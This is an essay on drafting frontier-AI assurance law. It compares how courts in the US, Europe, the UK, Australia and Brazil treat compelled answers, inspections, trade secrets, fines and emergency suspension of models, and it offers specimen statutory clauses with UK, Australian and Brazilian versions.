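European courts put less weight on whether speech is commercial. A company can rely on freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights and, where EU law applies, on the freedom to conduct a business. The state can restrict either freedom for a legitimate aim if the restriction is suited to that aim, no milder measure would work as well, and the burden is not excessive.

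This test can support giving information to a regulator but weigh against publishing it. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' ultimate owners to the public, though authorities investigating money laundering kept their access. The case concerned the privacy of individuals, which European courts protect more strongly than a company's interest in avoiding embarrassment, but it is still a good reason to justify disclosure to each audience separately.

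The FRONTIER Act requires the compliance audit report to list everyone who worked on the audit. The regulator needs those names to check for conflicts of interest. The public can probably judge the report from the names of the firm and its lead auditor and a description of any conflicts, without knowing which junior engineer ran the tests. A European clause should keep the full list out of the published version.

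### Compelled answers and later prosecutions

An assessor or regulator may have to ask people questions whose honest answers could get them prosecuted. Suppose a manager at the developer in the earlier examples let engineers use the model without its refusals, in breach of an emergency order. If the law makes her answer questions about this, prosecutors might want to read her answers to a jury.

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem in *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996). Government inspectors had used statutory powers to make Ernest Saunders, the former head of the brewer Guinness, answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors then used transcripts of his answers at his trial. The Court held that using the transcripts made the trial unfair, but it did not object to the inspectors' power to ask the questions. It also said that the protection does not cover material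 that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. The manager's answers would therefore need protection, but the computer logs showing who used the model would not.

*Orkem v. Commission* (1989) gives companies a narrower right in EU competition cases. The Court of Justice held that the European Commission can make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions, but cannot make it admit the breach that the Commission has to prove. An AI regulator following this rule could ask a developer how many disguised requests it sent and who read the results, but should not demand that it explain why it broke the law.

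Other countries give companies less protection. The High Court of Australia held in *Environment Protection Authority v. Caltex* (1993) that a company cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination, and the US Supreme Court has taken a similar view since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). Individuals can claim it in both countries, so a model clause should protect them everywhere and leave companies to local law:

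> (1) A person must answer a question asked under this Act even if the answer might incriminate that person.
> (2) The answer [and any evidence obtained because of it] cannot be used against that person in criminal or penalty proceedings, except proceedings for giving a false answer.
> (3) This section does not protect documents, logs, model weights or other material that exists independently of the answer.

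An American statute would need the words in brackets. The Supreme Court held in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that the state can force a witness to give incriminating testimony only if it uses neither the testimony nor any evidence derived from it against the witness. A country that does not need the bracketed words should think carefully before adding them, because they make prosecution harder. Officials may later have to prove that they found each piece of evidence independently of the testimony.

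The clause should also apply to evidence that the regulator sends abroad. Unless the receiving government promises in writing to honour the clause, a British regulator could protect the manager from prosecution in London but supply the evidence for a prosecution in California.

### Inspecting premises and copying data

Companies also have rights over their offices and servers. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), French competition investigators had entered road-building companies' offices and seized documents without a judge's permission. The European Court of Human Rights held that business premises can count as a "home" under the Convention and that the investigators had violated the companies' rights. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), the same court accepted tax officials' demand for a copy of a company's server, partly because of safeguards such as sealing the copy while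 the company's complaint was pending.

For AI assurance, this suggests different rules for ordinary and forced access. An assessor who visits by appointment, or logs in through an account the developer provides, should not need a warrant each time. Officials who want to enter against the developer's wishes should get one, except where the delay would allow serious harm or the destruction of evidence. The warrant should name the premises and the kinds of data officials can copy, and let the developer ask a judge to exclude legal advice or unrelated material before anyone reads it.

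American law is similar. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that routine workplace safety inspections require a warrant if the employer refuses consent. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it held that a hotel must have a chance to challenge a demand for its guest records before facing a penalty for refusing. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer no procedure for challenging an IVO's request for access, but allows a fine of up to $1 million for each day of refusal. A court might distinguish *Patel* because the developer chooses and hires the IVO, although the statute requires it to do so.

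A short addition to the access clause would avoid the dispute:

> If the developer challenges a request in [name of court] within [two] working days, no penalty accrues for withholding the disputed material until the court decides. The developer must preserve the material and provide everything not in dispute.

A court challenge protects a developer with a genuine objection, but a developer could also use one to delay an assessment. The court should therefore have a short deadline to rule and be able to impose the penalty from the original date if the challenge was abusive.

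### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the American government to take private property without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had submitted pesticide data to a federal agency. Publishing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while the law promised confidentiality, but not if it had done so after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure. In the second case, Monsanto knew the conditions when it applied for permission to sell its products.

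Later courts have disagreed about how much a company must accept as a condition of doing business. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston struck down Massachusetts's rules on disclosing cigarette ingredients because the state could have published the companies' recipes. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Oregon's law on reporting drug prices against speech and property claims. Oregon can publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it, but the drug companies were challenging the law in general, and the state had not yet published any.

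The companies' trade association, PhRMA, asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that the ruling leaves manufacturers unable ever to claim compensation for the loss of their secrets (PhRMA, 2026). That is the losing side's reading, and a court could treat a challenge to an actual publication of secrets differently from a challenge to the law as a whole.

xAI also claimed that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets. Bernal accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret but said that xAI had not shown its datasets or methods to be uniquely sensitive compared with competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. A developer of a frontier model might have better evidence about its training methods than xAI offered about its data.

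Disclosure to an assessor is much easier to defend than publication, because a secret keeps its value if the assessor does not reveal it. The Act should forbid assessors to use what they learn for another client and make them liable for leaks. It should also state in advance who will see the material and when it might become public. This advance notice is important under *Monsanto*. The FRONTIER Act exempts IVO reports from the freedom-of-information law, and a developer could reasonably rely on that exemption when it opens its files. If a later Congress repealed the exemption, it would be safest to do so only for new reports.

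Australia's Constitution requires "just terms" when the Commonwealth acquires property. In *JT International v. Commonwealth* (2012), the High Court upheld a plain packaging law for cigarettes because it restricted tobacco companies' use of their trade marks without giving the Commonwealth or anyone else a proprietary benefit. A safety inspection fits that reasoning fairly well, but an order to give model weights to a public laboratory might not, because the laboratory could then use them for its own research.

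The European Convention protects companies' possessions too, but allows the state to control how they are used if it strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's. Returning or deleting material after an assessment, except for records needed as evidence, would help a government meet that test.

### Who can impose a fine

A clause that lets a regulator impose fines directly may be lawful in one country and invalid in the next.

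| Legal system | Leading case | Holding | What the drafter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | *SEC v. Jarkesy*, Supreme Court, 2024 | Defendants have a right to a jury when the securities regulator seeks civil penalties for fraud | Make the regulator sue in a federal court |
| Australia | *Boilermakers*, High Court, 1956 | Only courts can exercise federal judicial power, and federal courts cannot take on unrelated non-judicial work | Let the regulator ask a court for a penalty |
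| Ireland | *Zalewski*, Supreme Court, 2021 | Officials outside the courts can decide employment claims as a limited judicial function, but the law cannot require every hearing to be private | Have a court confirm each fine |
| European Convention | *Menarini v. Italy*, European Court of Human Rights, 2011 | An authority can impose a punitive competition fine if a court can fully review it | Provide an appeal on facts, law and amount |

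The FRONTIER Act already meets the American requirement, because attorneys general have to sue for its fines. A regulator could be allowed to bring its own cases without conflicting with *Jarkesy*, provided a court still imposed the fine. The jury might decide only whether the developer broke the law, since the Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987) that a judge can set the amount of a civil penalty.

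In Australia, a regulator can send an infringement notice that lets a company pay a fixed sum instead of going to court. This is a quick way to deal with a late report, but the company must be free to refuse and make the regulator prove its case. For emergency orders, the second half of the *Boilermakers* rule matters, because it bars federal courts from exercising non-judicial power. A clause that required a federal judge to decide whether releasing a model is "good for Australia" might give the judge a political decision. Judges can still assess future danger. In *Thomas v. Mowbray* (2007), the High Court allowed courts to impose restrictions on people to prevent terrorism because the statute gave them a legal test to apply. A clause on extending an emergency order should likewise give the court a test based on the likelihood and severity of harm.

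Ireland's Constitution allows bodies other than courts to exercise limited judicial functions only in non-criminal matters, and *Zalewski* does not settle whether imposing a very large regulatory fine would qualify. Irish data protection law requires a court to confirm any fine that a company does not appeal, which is a useful precedent for an AI regulator.

The European rule requires more than a check on whether the regulator followed its procedures. If a regulator fined a developer €30 million for hiding test results, the court would have to be able to decide for itself whether the developer hid them and whether €30 million was too much. A suitable clause is short:

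> A developer may appeal against a penalty to [name of court], which may decide any question of fact or law and may cancel, reduce or increase the penalty.

The power to increase a penalty discourages hopeless appeals, although some countries may regard it as unfair to the appellant.

### Court review of emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act restricts the courts most when the government first shuts down a model. Under section 8(k), no court can review or suspend a provisional order on ordinary legal grounds until the Secretary of Commerce issues a final order. Until then, the developer can ask for a hearing before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses. The Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the provisional order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The developer can also apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

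Once an order is final, the developer can sue in the federal trial court in Washington, DC. The court must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it, which it can do only if the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The case for this delay is strongest in the first few days. Officials may have one alarming test result and no time to write it up for a judge. If the court lifted the order and the model then helped someone release a virus, a later ruling could not undo the harm. American courts accept that some dangers justify acting before a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld immediate orders to stop dangerous mining under a law that let mining companies get a prompt decision on temporary relief and then go to court.

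The argument weakens over time because officials have had time to assemble their evidence. A provisional order can last 45 days. At the $40 million a day assumed in the earlier example, a mistaken order lasting that long would cost $1.8 billion, and the bill provides no compensation. The official who hears the complaint works for, or is chosen by, the person who made the order.

If the Secretary lets a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, the condition for ordinary review is never met. An administration could therefore shut down a model for six weeks and never have to defend its reasons in court. If the developer broke the order in the meantime, a court asked to enforce it would have to do so, and anyone who broke it wilfully could face prison. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987) that there must be some meaningful review of an administrative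 decision that plays a critical role in a criminal conviction. A defendant prosecuted for breaking an unreviewed provisional order could object on that ground.

The exception for constitutional claims expressly preserves only claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It does not clearly preserve a developer's claim that the Secretary issued a particular order to punish it for criticising the president. A judge might still hear that claim, because the Supreme Court said in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak clearly to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims. Adding "or that any order made under it" to the exception would remove the doubt.

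The same restriction would probably fail in Australia. Section 75(v) of the Constitution lets people ask the High Court for orders against officers of the Commonwealth, who include ministers. In *Plaintiff S157* (2003), the Court held that Parliament cannot take away its power to correct officials who exceed their legal authority. In *Bodruddaza* (2007), it struck down a rigid deadline for immigration cases because the deadline unduly restricted access to the Court. Section 8(k) would impose a waiting period rather than a deadline, but this could restrict access more, since the order a developer wanted to challenge might expire before the developer could apply.

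In the United Kingdom, the result is less certain. *Privacy International* (2019) concerned a statute that barred anyone from questioning a surveillance tribunal's decisions in any court. By four votes to three, the UK Supreme Court held that the wording was not clear enough to stop the High Court from correcting the tribunal's legal errors. In 2022, Parliament used much more explicit wording to block most challenges to certain decisions of another tribunal, and the High Court gave effect to it in *Oceana* (2023). Section 8(k) is also explicit, and at first it only postpones review. A British judge might accept a short postponement but would have good reason to read the clause narrowly if the minister let the order expire without issuing a final one.

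A parliament can protect the public during the first few days without excluding the courts:

> (1) A developer may challenge an emergency order in [name of court] as soon as it receives the order.
> (2) The court must hear the challenge within [five] days and may hear evidence in private where publication would create a serious risk of harm.
> (3) The order remains in force until the court decides, unless the court finds it clearly unlawful.
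> (4) The court may decide whether an order was lawful even after the order has expired or been withdrawn.

Paragraph (3) keeps a judge from releasing a dangerous model merely because the technical evidence is difficult, while still allowing quick relief if, for example, the minister has named the wrong company. Five days is a short time for a court with no experience of AI. The Act should let the judge appoint an independent technical adviser, who should not come from the firm whose assessment led to the order.

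## A specimen set of clauses adapted to the United Kingdom, Australia and Brazil

The author drafted the six clauses below as an illustration. No parliament, government or organisation has issued them, and they are not legal advice. Square brackets mark the choices each country has to make. A complete Act would also need provisions on publication, whistleblowers, liability and the release of model weights.

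### The six clauses

**Clause 1: Covered developer**

> (1) A covered developer is a person who—
> (a) has trained a general-purpose AI model using more than [10²⁶] operations in total,
> (b) has spent more than [US$1 billion] on AI development in the past [12] months, and
> (c) supplies a model in [country], directly or through another business.
> (2) [Regulator] may designate another developer whose model, supplied in [country], could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. It must publish its reasons.
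> (3) Catastrophic harm means the death or serious injury of more than [50] people[, or damage above [US$1 billion],] in one incident or a series of connected incidents.

*Note: The spending test covers a rich laboratory with few sales, and the power to designate covers a dangerous model trained with less computing.*

**Clause 2: Duty to obtain an assessment**

> (1) A covered developer must obtain a report from an approved assessor—
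> (a) at least once every [six] months, and
> (b) before it releases a model or makes a change that could materially increase the risk of catastrophic harm.
> (2) For each standard under clause 6, the assessor must find that the developer meets it, does not meet it, or has supplied insufficient evidence.
> (3) The assessor must send the full report to [regulator] and the developer at the same time.
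> (4) The developer must then wait [14] days, or less if [regulator] agrees, before the release or change.

*Note: The wait applies whatever the assessor finds, so a private assessor cannot hold up a release by writing an unfavourable report.*

**Clause 3: Approval of assessors**

> (1) [Regulator] may approve an assessor only if satisfied that the assessor is competent in the relevant category of risk and independent of every developer it will examine.
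> (2) [Regulator] must choose the assessor for each report, and the developer must pay the assessor's reasonable fee.
> (3) An assessor's opinion does not by itself prohibit the supply or use of a model.
> (4) [Regulator] may recognise an assessor approved in [listed country].
> (5) If no approved assessor is available, [regulator] must carry out the assessment.

*Note: The developer pays but does not choose, so an assessor has less reason to please it.*

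**Clause 4: Access**

> (1) Within [five] working days of a written request, a developer must give its assessor whatever access the assessor reasonably needs to records, staff, systems and models, including models used only inside the company.
> (2) The developer may impose security conditions that are no stricter than necessary.
> (3) If the developer applies to [court] within [two] working days, it may withhold disputed material until the court rules.
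> (4) Nobody may use a person's compelled answer as evidence against that person, except in proceedings for a false answer.
> (5) This clause does not require a developer to disclose source code.

*Note: The clause covers internal models but leaves out source code, which some trade agreements protect.*

**Clause 5: Response to findings and temporary suspension**

> (1) Within [14] days of an adverse or inconclusive report, [regulator] must decide what the developer has to correct and by when.
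> (2) [Regulator or court] may impose a penalty of up to [amount] on a developer that misses the deadline or otherwise breaks this Act.
> (3) [Official] may suspend a model in [country] if the model poses a serious risk of catastrophic harm before [court] could decide an application.
> (4) The suspension ends after [72] hours unless [official] has applied to [court], and after [14] days unless the court extends it.
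> (5) The developer may challenge the suspension in [court] immediately.

*Note: An official can stop a model quickly, but only a court can keep it off the market for longer than two weeks.*

**Clause 6: Rule-making, review and commencement**

> (1) [Minister] may by regulations set standards for clause 2 and change the number of operations in clause 1 to a number between [10²⁵] and [10²⁷].
> (2) Regulations take effect only after [legislature] approves them.
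> (3) [Independent reviewer] must review this Act every [three] years and report to [legislature].
> (4) Clauses 1, 3 and 6 begin on [date], and the others [18] months later.
> (5) Until the first standards take effect, assessors must ask whether the developer takes reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

*Note: A fixed starting date and a temporary standard prevent a minister from blocking the duty by never making regulations.*

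The 14 days in clause 2 match the 14 days in clause 5. If an assessor sends a damning report on 1 March, the regulator has until 15 March to order a correction, and it can require the developer to finish the correction before release. Without the wait before release, the developer could release the model the same day it received the report. The regulator can shorten the wait so that a developer with a good report is not delayed needlessly.

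The blanks need names before the clauses can work. These are the choices in the three versions:

| Blank | United Kingdom | Australia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Ofcom | Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) | National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) |
| Who can suspend a model first | Ofcom's chief executive | The Minister | A federal judge |
| Court | Upper Tribunal | Federal Court | Federal courts |
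| Who sets the standards | Secretary of State | The Minister | ANPD |
| Maximum penalty | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | A$50 million | 10% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million |

In the extracts that follow, bold type marks words that differ from the specimen. Filled blanks are in ordinary type.

### United Kingdom

Ofcom, the communications regulator, is the quickest choice of regulator for the United Kingdom. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can already appoint a skilled person to examine an online service at the company's expense. The maximum penalty in the table also comes from that Act. Ofcom knows much less than AISI about biological weapons or loss of control, so it would depend on AISI's evidence. The Commons committee wants a new regulator instead. Parliament could start with Ofcom and transfer the work later by changing the definition of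 "regulator", without rewriting the duties.

Clauses 1 to 4 need no changes beyond the names. Clause 5 needs two additions:

> (2) Ofcom may impose a penalty of up to [£18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher] on a developer that misses the deadline or otherwise breaks this Act. **The developer may appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which may decide any question of fact or law and may cancel, reduce or increase the penalty.**
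> **(6) Within [24] hours of suspending a model, Ofcom must notify the Scottish Ministers, the Welsh Ministers and the Executive Office in Northern Ireland.**

The appeal provides the full review that the European Convention requires when a regulator sets its own fines. The Upper Tribunal also sits for the whole of the United Kingdom, so Ofcom would not have to bring separate applications in London, Edinburgh and Belfast.

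Section 19 of the Human Rights Act 1998 requires the minister in charge of the bill to tell each House, before second reading, either that the bill is compatible with Convention rights or that the minister cannot say so but the Government wants to proceed anyway. The protection for compelled answers in clause 4 and the appeal in clause 5 would make it much easier for the minister to say that the bill is compatible.

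The devolved governments receive notice because health is devolved and a suspension could take a model away from Scottish hospitals overnight. The Scotland Act 1998 does not mention AI, but most of the duties on developers should fall under product safety, internet services and national security, which the Act reserves to Westminster. By convention, Westminster does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the devolved legislature's consent. Courts do not enforce the convention, but ignoring it would start a dispute unrelated to AI safety. Ministers should therefore ask for consent early if the devolved governments think the suspension provisions need it.

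The changes to clause 6 set the parliamentary procedure and the Act's geographical extent:

> (2) **The Secretary of State must make regulations by statutory instrument, after laying a draft before Parliament and obtaining each House's approval by resolution. The Secretary of State must publish with the draft the advice of the AI Security Institute or any body that replaces it.**
> **(6) This Act extends to England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland.**

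British lawyers call this the draft affirmative procedure. The Commons debates the draft in a Delegated Legislation Committee or in the chamber, and the Lords debates it in Grand Committee or in the chamber, according to *Draft affirmative Work packages*, an online catalogue of parliamentary business listing 1,667 such cases. Under the weaker negative procedure, regulations normally stand unless either House objects. A vote in both Houses is worth the time it takes because regulations under clause 6 would decide which companies owe the duty and how safe their models have to be.

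The words "or any body that replaces it" are necessary because the Government could rename or close AISI without consulting Parliament.

The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024) asks drafters of government bills to make them as easy as possible to understand. The specimen's short subsections and plain verbs fit that aim fairly well. Parliamentary counsel would still have to define "supplies", "model" and "worldwide revenue", and the definitions could easily be longer than the six clauses.

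### Australia

The ACCC already enforces Australian product safety law and asks the Federal Court to penalise companies that break it. It would need technical help, perhaps from the AI Safety Institute that the Australian government announced in November 2025. Clauses 2, 3 and 4 need only the right names. Clause 1 has to connect the duty to a power that the Constitution gives the federal Parliament:

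> (1) A covered developer is a **constitutional corporation that**— [paragraphs (a) to (c) as in the specimen]
> **(4) A constitutional corporation is a corporation to which section 51(xx) of the Constitution applies.**
> **(5) This Act also applies to any other person who meets the conditions in subsection (1) and supplies the model—**
> **(a) in trade or commerce with another country or among the States, or**
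> **(b) over a communications service to which section 51(v) of the Constitution applies.**
> **(6) Subsections (1) and (5) operate independently.**

A developer incorporated in Delaware is a foreign corporation, so subsection (1) covers it. Subsection (5) is for the partnerships and universities that the corporations power might not cover, and subsection (6) keeps the grounds separate. The power in clause 1(2) to designate a developer would need the same limits.

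Clause 5 changes because only a court can impose the penalty:

> (2) **On the ACCC's application, the Federal Court** may **order a developer to pay** a penalty of up to [A$50 million] **if the court finds that the developer missed** the deadline or otherwise **broke** this Act.
> (4) The suspension ends after [72] hours unless the Minister has applied to the Federal Court, and after [14] days unless the court **orders the developer to keep the model suspended because the serious risk remains**.
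> **(6) Nothing in this Act limits the High Court's jurisdiction under section 75(v) of the Constitution.**

The specimen lets a court "extend" an official's suspension. In Australia, it is safer for the court to make its own order under a legal test. The Minister's first order should be less controversial, because Australian consumer law already lets a minister ban unsafe goods temporarily, and a short ban meant to prevent harm does not punish anyone.

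Without subsection (6), a reader might think that clause 5(5) makes the Federal Court the only place to challenge a suspension. The subsection adds nothing to the High Court's power, which Parliament could not remove.

Clause 6 could keep the specimen's requirement for a vote in both Houses, but Australian drafters would normally rely on disallowance instead. This has a drawback here. Regulations often take effect while a House can still disallow them, so a developer might spend months preparing for a standard that the Senate then rejected. One changed sentence would avoid this:

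> (2) Regulations take effect only after **the period in which either House may disallow them has ended**.

The disallowance period depends on sitting days, so it could last several months if Parliament was in recess. If a smaller model suddenly became dangerous, the ACCC could act without waiting by designating the model's developer under clause 1.

### Brazil

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies postponed its vote on the country's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, until after the October 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026). Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026) reports that on 11 November the bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, still called regulation the great challenge. He said that traditional legislation cannot keep up with the technology and wanted flexible rules that allow frequent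 updates.

#### Who introduces the bill

In Brazil, the choice of regulator depends on who introduces the bill, because only the president may propose new federal bodies. *Limites da iniciativa parlamentar sobre políticas públicas*, a study published by the Brazilian Senate, examines this exclusive right, which may also rule out a bill from a member of Congress that gives an existing body new functions. A member's bill that used fines to pay for assessments through a new public fund could meet the same objection, because an executive body would have to run the fund.

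*Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025) reproduces the president's governance bill, PL 6237/2025, which names ANPD as the AI regulator for every activity that no specialised agency supervises. Under this rule, ANPD would probably regulate the training of general-purpose models, since no Brazilian agency specialises in it.

A member of Congress could instead copy a technique from the Digital ECA, the law on protecting children online, which gives powers to an "autonomous administrative authority" without naming it. A decree gave the job to ANPD on 17 September 2025, the day the president signed the law, according to a timeline by Ortunho Junior (2025), the agency's director-president. In the specimen, the blank would read "the federal authority that the president designates". This reduces the risk of a successful challenge but may not remove it, because Congress would still be describing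 new work for the executive. The safest course is to add the assurance clauses to a bill that the president has introduced.

#### What ANPD can do already

A provisional measure of September 2025 made ANPD a regulatory agency, and Congress converted it into law in February 2026, according to ANPD. The law, *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026), also created a permanent career for data-protection regulators. The agency has technical and financial autonomy, but its purpose under *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (Presidência da República, 2026) is to protect personal data and children's rights online. An assurance law would have to add catastrophic risk to the agency's purposes and pay for specialists in it. ANPD (2024), which is not a neutral judge of its own suitability, has described itself as the most suitable body to lead AI regulation.

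PL 6237/2025 contains parts that an assurance law could reuse. Article 8 lets regulators designate general-purpose models as having "material relevance", which could support designation under clause 1. Article 5 lets ANPD accredit institutions to access data for audits and research, but not to access staff or systems. The audit power in article 8 covers AI applications that are high-risk or have significant legal effects, but does not mention models. A developer could argue that a dangerous model on its own premises is not yet an application, so Brazil would still need clauses 2 and 4.

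The same bill creates a council above ANPD, made up of the heads of ANPD and up to five ministries. CGI.br (2026), the committee that sets guidelines for the Brazilian internet, points out that this council would be the highest authority, whereas PL 2338/2023 gives ANPD the leading role. Ministers can reasonably set general policy, but they should not decide whether a particular developer must correct a fault. Clause 5 therefore names ANPD rather than the council.

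#### The Brazilian text

Brazilian statutes consist of articles. The opening text of an article, called the *caput*, states the main rule. Paragraphs marked § add conditions or exceptions, roman numerals introduce lists, and numbers usually appear in both figures and words. All six clauses need this form, and a Portuguese text. The substance of clauses 1, 2 and 3 can stay as it is. Clause 4 needs one different sentence, because Brazil's Supreme Court recognises a broad right not to incriminate oneself:

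> § 3º **Nobody has to answer a question if the answer might incriminate that person.**

Brazil's Congress could also drop clause 4's exclusion of source code after checking the country's trade agreements. A British or Australian drafter would keep the exclusion because of the CPTPP, which Brazil has not joined.

Clause 5 follows the Digital ECA more closely than the specimen. Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (2025) has the administrative authority issue warnings and fines, but allows only a court to suspend or prohibit a company's activities.

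> Art. 5º Within 14 (fourteen) days of an adverse or inconclusive report, ANPD must decide what the developer has to correct and by when.
> § 1º **ANPD may impose** on a developer that misses the deadline or otherwise breaks this Law:
> **I – a warning, with up to 30 (thirty) days to make the correction; or**
> **II – a fine** of up to 10% (ten per cent) of its economic group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, **and in any case no more than** R$ 50,000,000.00 (fifty million reais) for each breach.
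> § 2º **A foreign developer's branch, subsidiary or office in Brazil is jointly liable for the fine.**
> § 3º **At ANPD's request, a federal judge** may suspend a model in Brazil if it poses a serious risk of catastrophic harm, **and may order internet providers to block it.**

The Brazilian clause improves on the Digital ECA, the law it copies, in two ways. The Digital ECA puts the R$50 million limit at the end of a long sentence, after an alternative fine for companies without revenue, so a reader could argue about whether the limit applies to both kinds of fine. The clause adds the words "in any case" to make clear that it does. The Digital ECA also makes a foreign company's branches, offices and establishments liable but does not mention separately incorporated subsidiaries, which are a common way to do business abroad, so the clause adds them.

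Congress could make suspension faster by letting an agency order it, which has a precedent in Brazilian law. In July 2024 ANPD used its data-protection powers to order Meta to stop training AI on Brazilian users' posts, and it lifted the order at the end of August after Meta accepted conditions. Requiring a judge's order would be more cautious, and Brazilian courts keep judges on duty outside normal hours for urgent cases. Either way, the developer can go to court, because article 5 of the Constitution guarantees access to the courts for any injury or threat to a right. The same article, in Senado Federal's *Constitution of the Federative Republic of Brazil*, lets authorities use private property when there is imminent public danger, with compensation afterwards for any damage. Switching off a model does not count as using it, but running it in a government laboratory might, so a law that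 allowed such runs should also provide for compensation.

Clause 6 needs the most rewriting, because Congress does not vote on decrees before they take effect. The president issues them to carry out a law faithfully, under article 84 of the Constitution, which Senado Federal's *Legislação citada* reproduces. A decree on the Digital ECA, in the text from the Presidência da República, cites that article and leaves part of the detailed regulation to ANPD. The specimen can divide the work in the same way:

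> Art. 6º **ANPD may** set standards for art. 2, **and the president may by decree** change the number of operations in art. 1 to one between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷.
> § 1º **Before setting or changing a standard, ANPD must publish its analysis of the regulatory impact and hold a public consultation for at least 45 (forty-five) days.**
> § 2º [Independent reviewer] must review this Law every 3 (three) years and report to the National Congress.
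> § 3º **Arts. 1, 3 and 6 enter into force on the date of publication, and the others 540 (five hundred and forty) days later.**

The temporary standard of reasonable care would become § 4º. Brazil's Congress has a weaker check here than the British Parliament, because it can suspend a decree that exceeds the law but not one that it merely thinks unwise. The fixed range for the number of operations therefore matters more in Brazil than in the other two countries.

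### One developer under the three versions

Suppose a laboratory incorporated in Delaware has trained a model with 2×10²⁶ operations and spends $2 billion a year on AI. It earns $4 billion a year worldwide, including R$600 million in Brazil, and has a sales subsidiary in each of the three countries. All three regulators have approved the same assessor, which sends them its report on day 0. The assessor has found that a contractor's login lets outsiders use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and that this version can shut down hospital networks.

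The duty to obtain the report, the choice of assessor and the access to internal models are the same in all three countries. Each regulator also has until day 14 to order corrections. Suppose each tells the developer to close the login by day 30, but the developer closes it on day 50. The table allows two days for a Brazilian judge to decide, counts the delay as one breach, and uses exchange rates of A$1.50 and R$5 to the US dollar.

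| Stage | United Kingdom | Australia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stops | Day 0, by Ofcom's order | Day 0, by the Minister's order | Day 2, by a judge's order |
| Who imposes the fine | Ofcom, with a full appeal | Federal Court | ANPD, with access to the courts |
| Maximum fine | $400 million | About $33 million | $10 million |
| Who is liable to pay | The American company | The American company | The American company and its Brazilian subsidiary |
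| An engineer who fears prosecution | Must answer, but prosecutors cannot use the answer | Must answer, but prosecutors cannot use the answer | May refuse to answer |

Brazilian hospitals would be exposed for two days longer than British or Australian ones. But if the assessor had made a mistake, a Brazilian judge might notice before anyone lost the service, while British and Australian customers could be without it for up to 14 days. In Britain, Ofcom's chief executive could act without asking a minister, but in Australia a politician would decide, and might hesitate if Washington objected.

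The fines differ because of the figures in the brackets, not the three constitutions. Australia's Parliament could set a maximum based on worldwide revenue and still leave the penalty to the Federal Court. Brazil's Congress could remove the R$50 million limit, but the maximum would then rise only to 10% of R$600 million, or $12 million. The developer might also pay nothing in Brazil if ANPD began with a warning on day 30 and gave the developer the full 30 days, because the developer would close the login ten days before the deadline.

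Brazil's smaller fine may be easier to collect. If the American company refused to pay, ANPD could seek the money from its subsidiary's bank account in São Paulo. The British and Australian versions do not make the local subsidiary liable, so Ofcom and the ACCC would probably have to rely on the developer's wish to keep selling in their countries. Britain and Australia could borrow the Brazilian paragraph, preferably with a limit for subsidiaries unconnected with the AI business.

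The assessor found the open login in computer records, so the engineer's silence would matter less. It could still matter a great deal if the question was who had known about the login and for how long. A British or Australian assessor could insist on an answer, while a Brazilian one might have to reconstruct events from messages and access logs.

The developer could also challenge the law itself. In the United Kingdom, a court could declare the Act incompatible with Convention rights, but the Act would stay in force until Parliament or ministers changed it. In Australia, the High Court could strike down part of the Act. The developer would have little chance of escaping clause 1 because it is plainly a foreign corporation. It would do better to argue that the Minister had no evidence of a serious risk. In Brazil, its lawyers would look first at who introduced the bill. If the president did,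 the argument about initiative would fail. If a member of Congress wrote ANPD's new powers into the text, the developer might defeat the fine without disputing that it left the login open.
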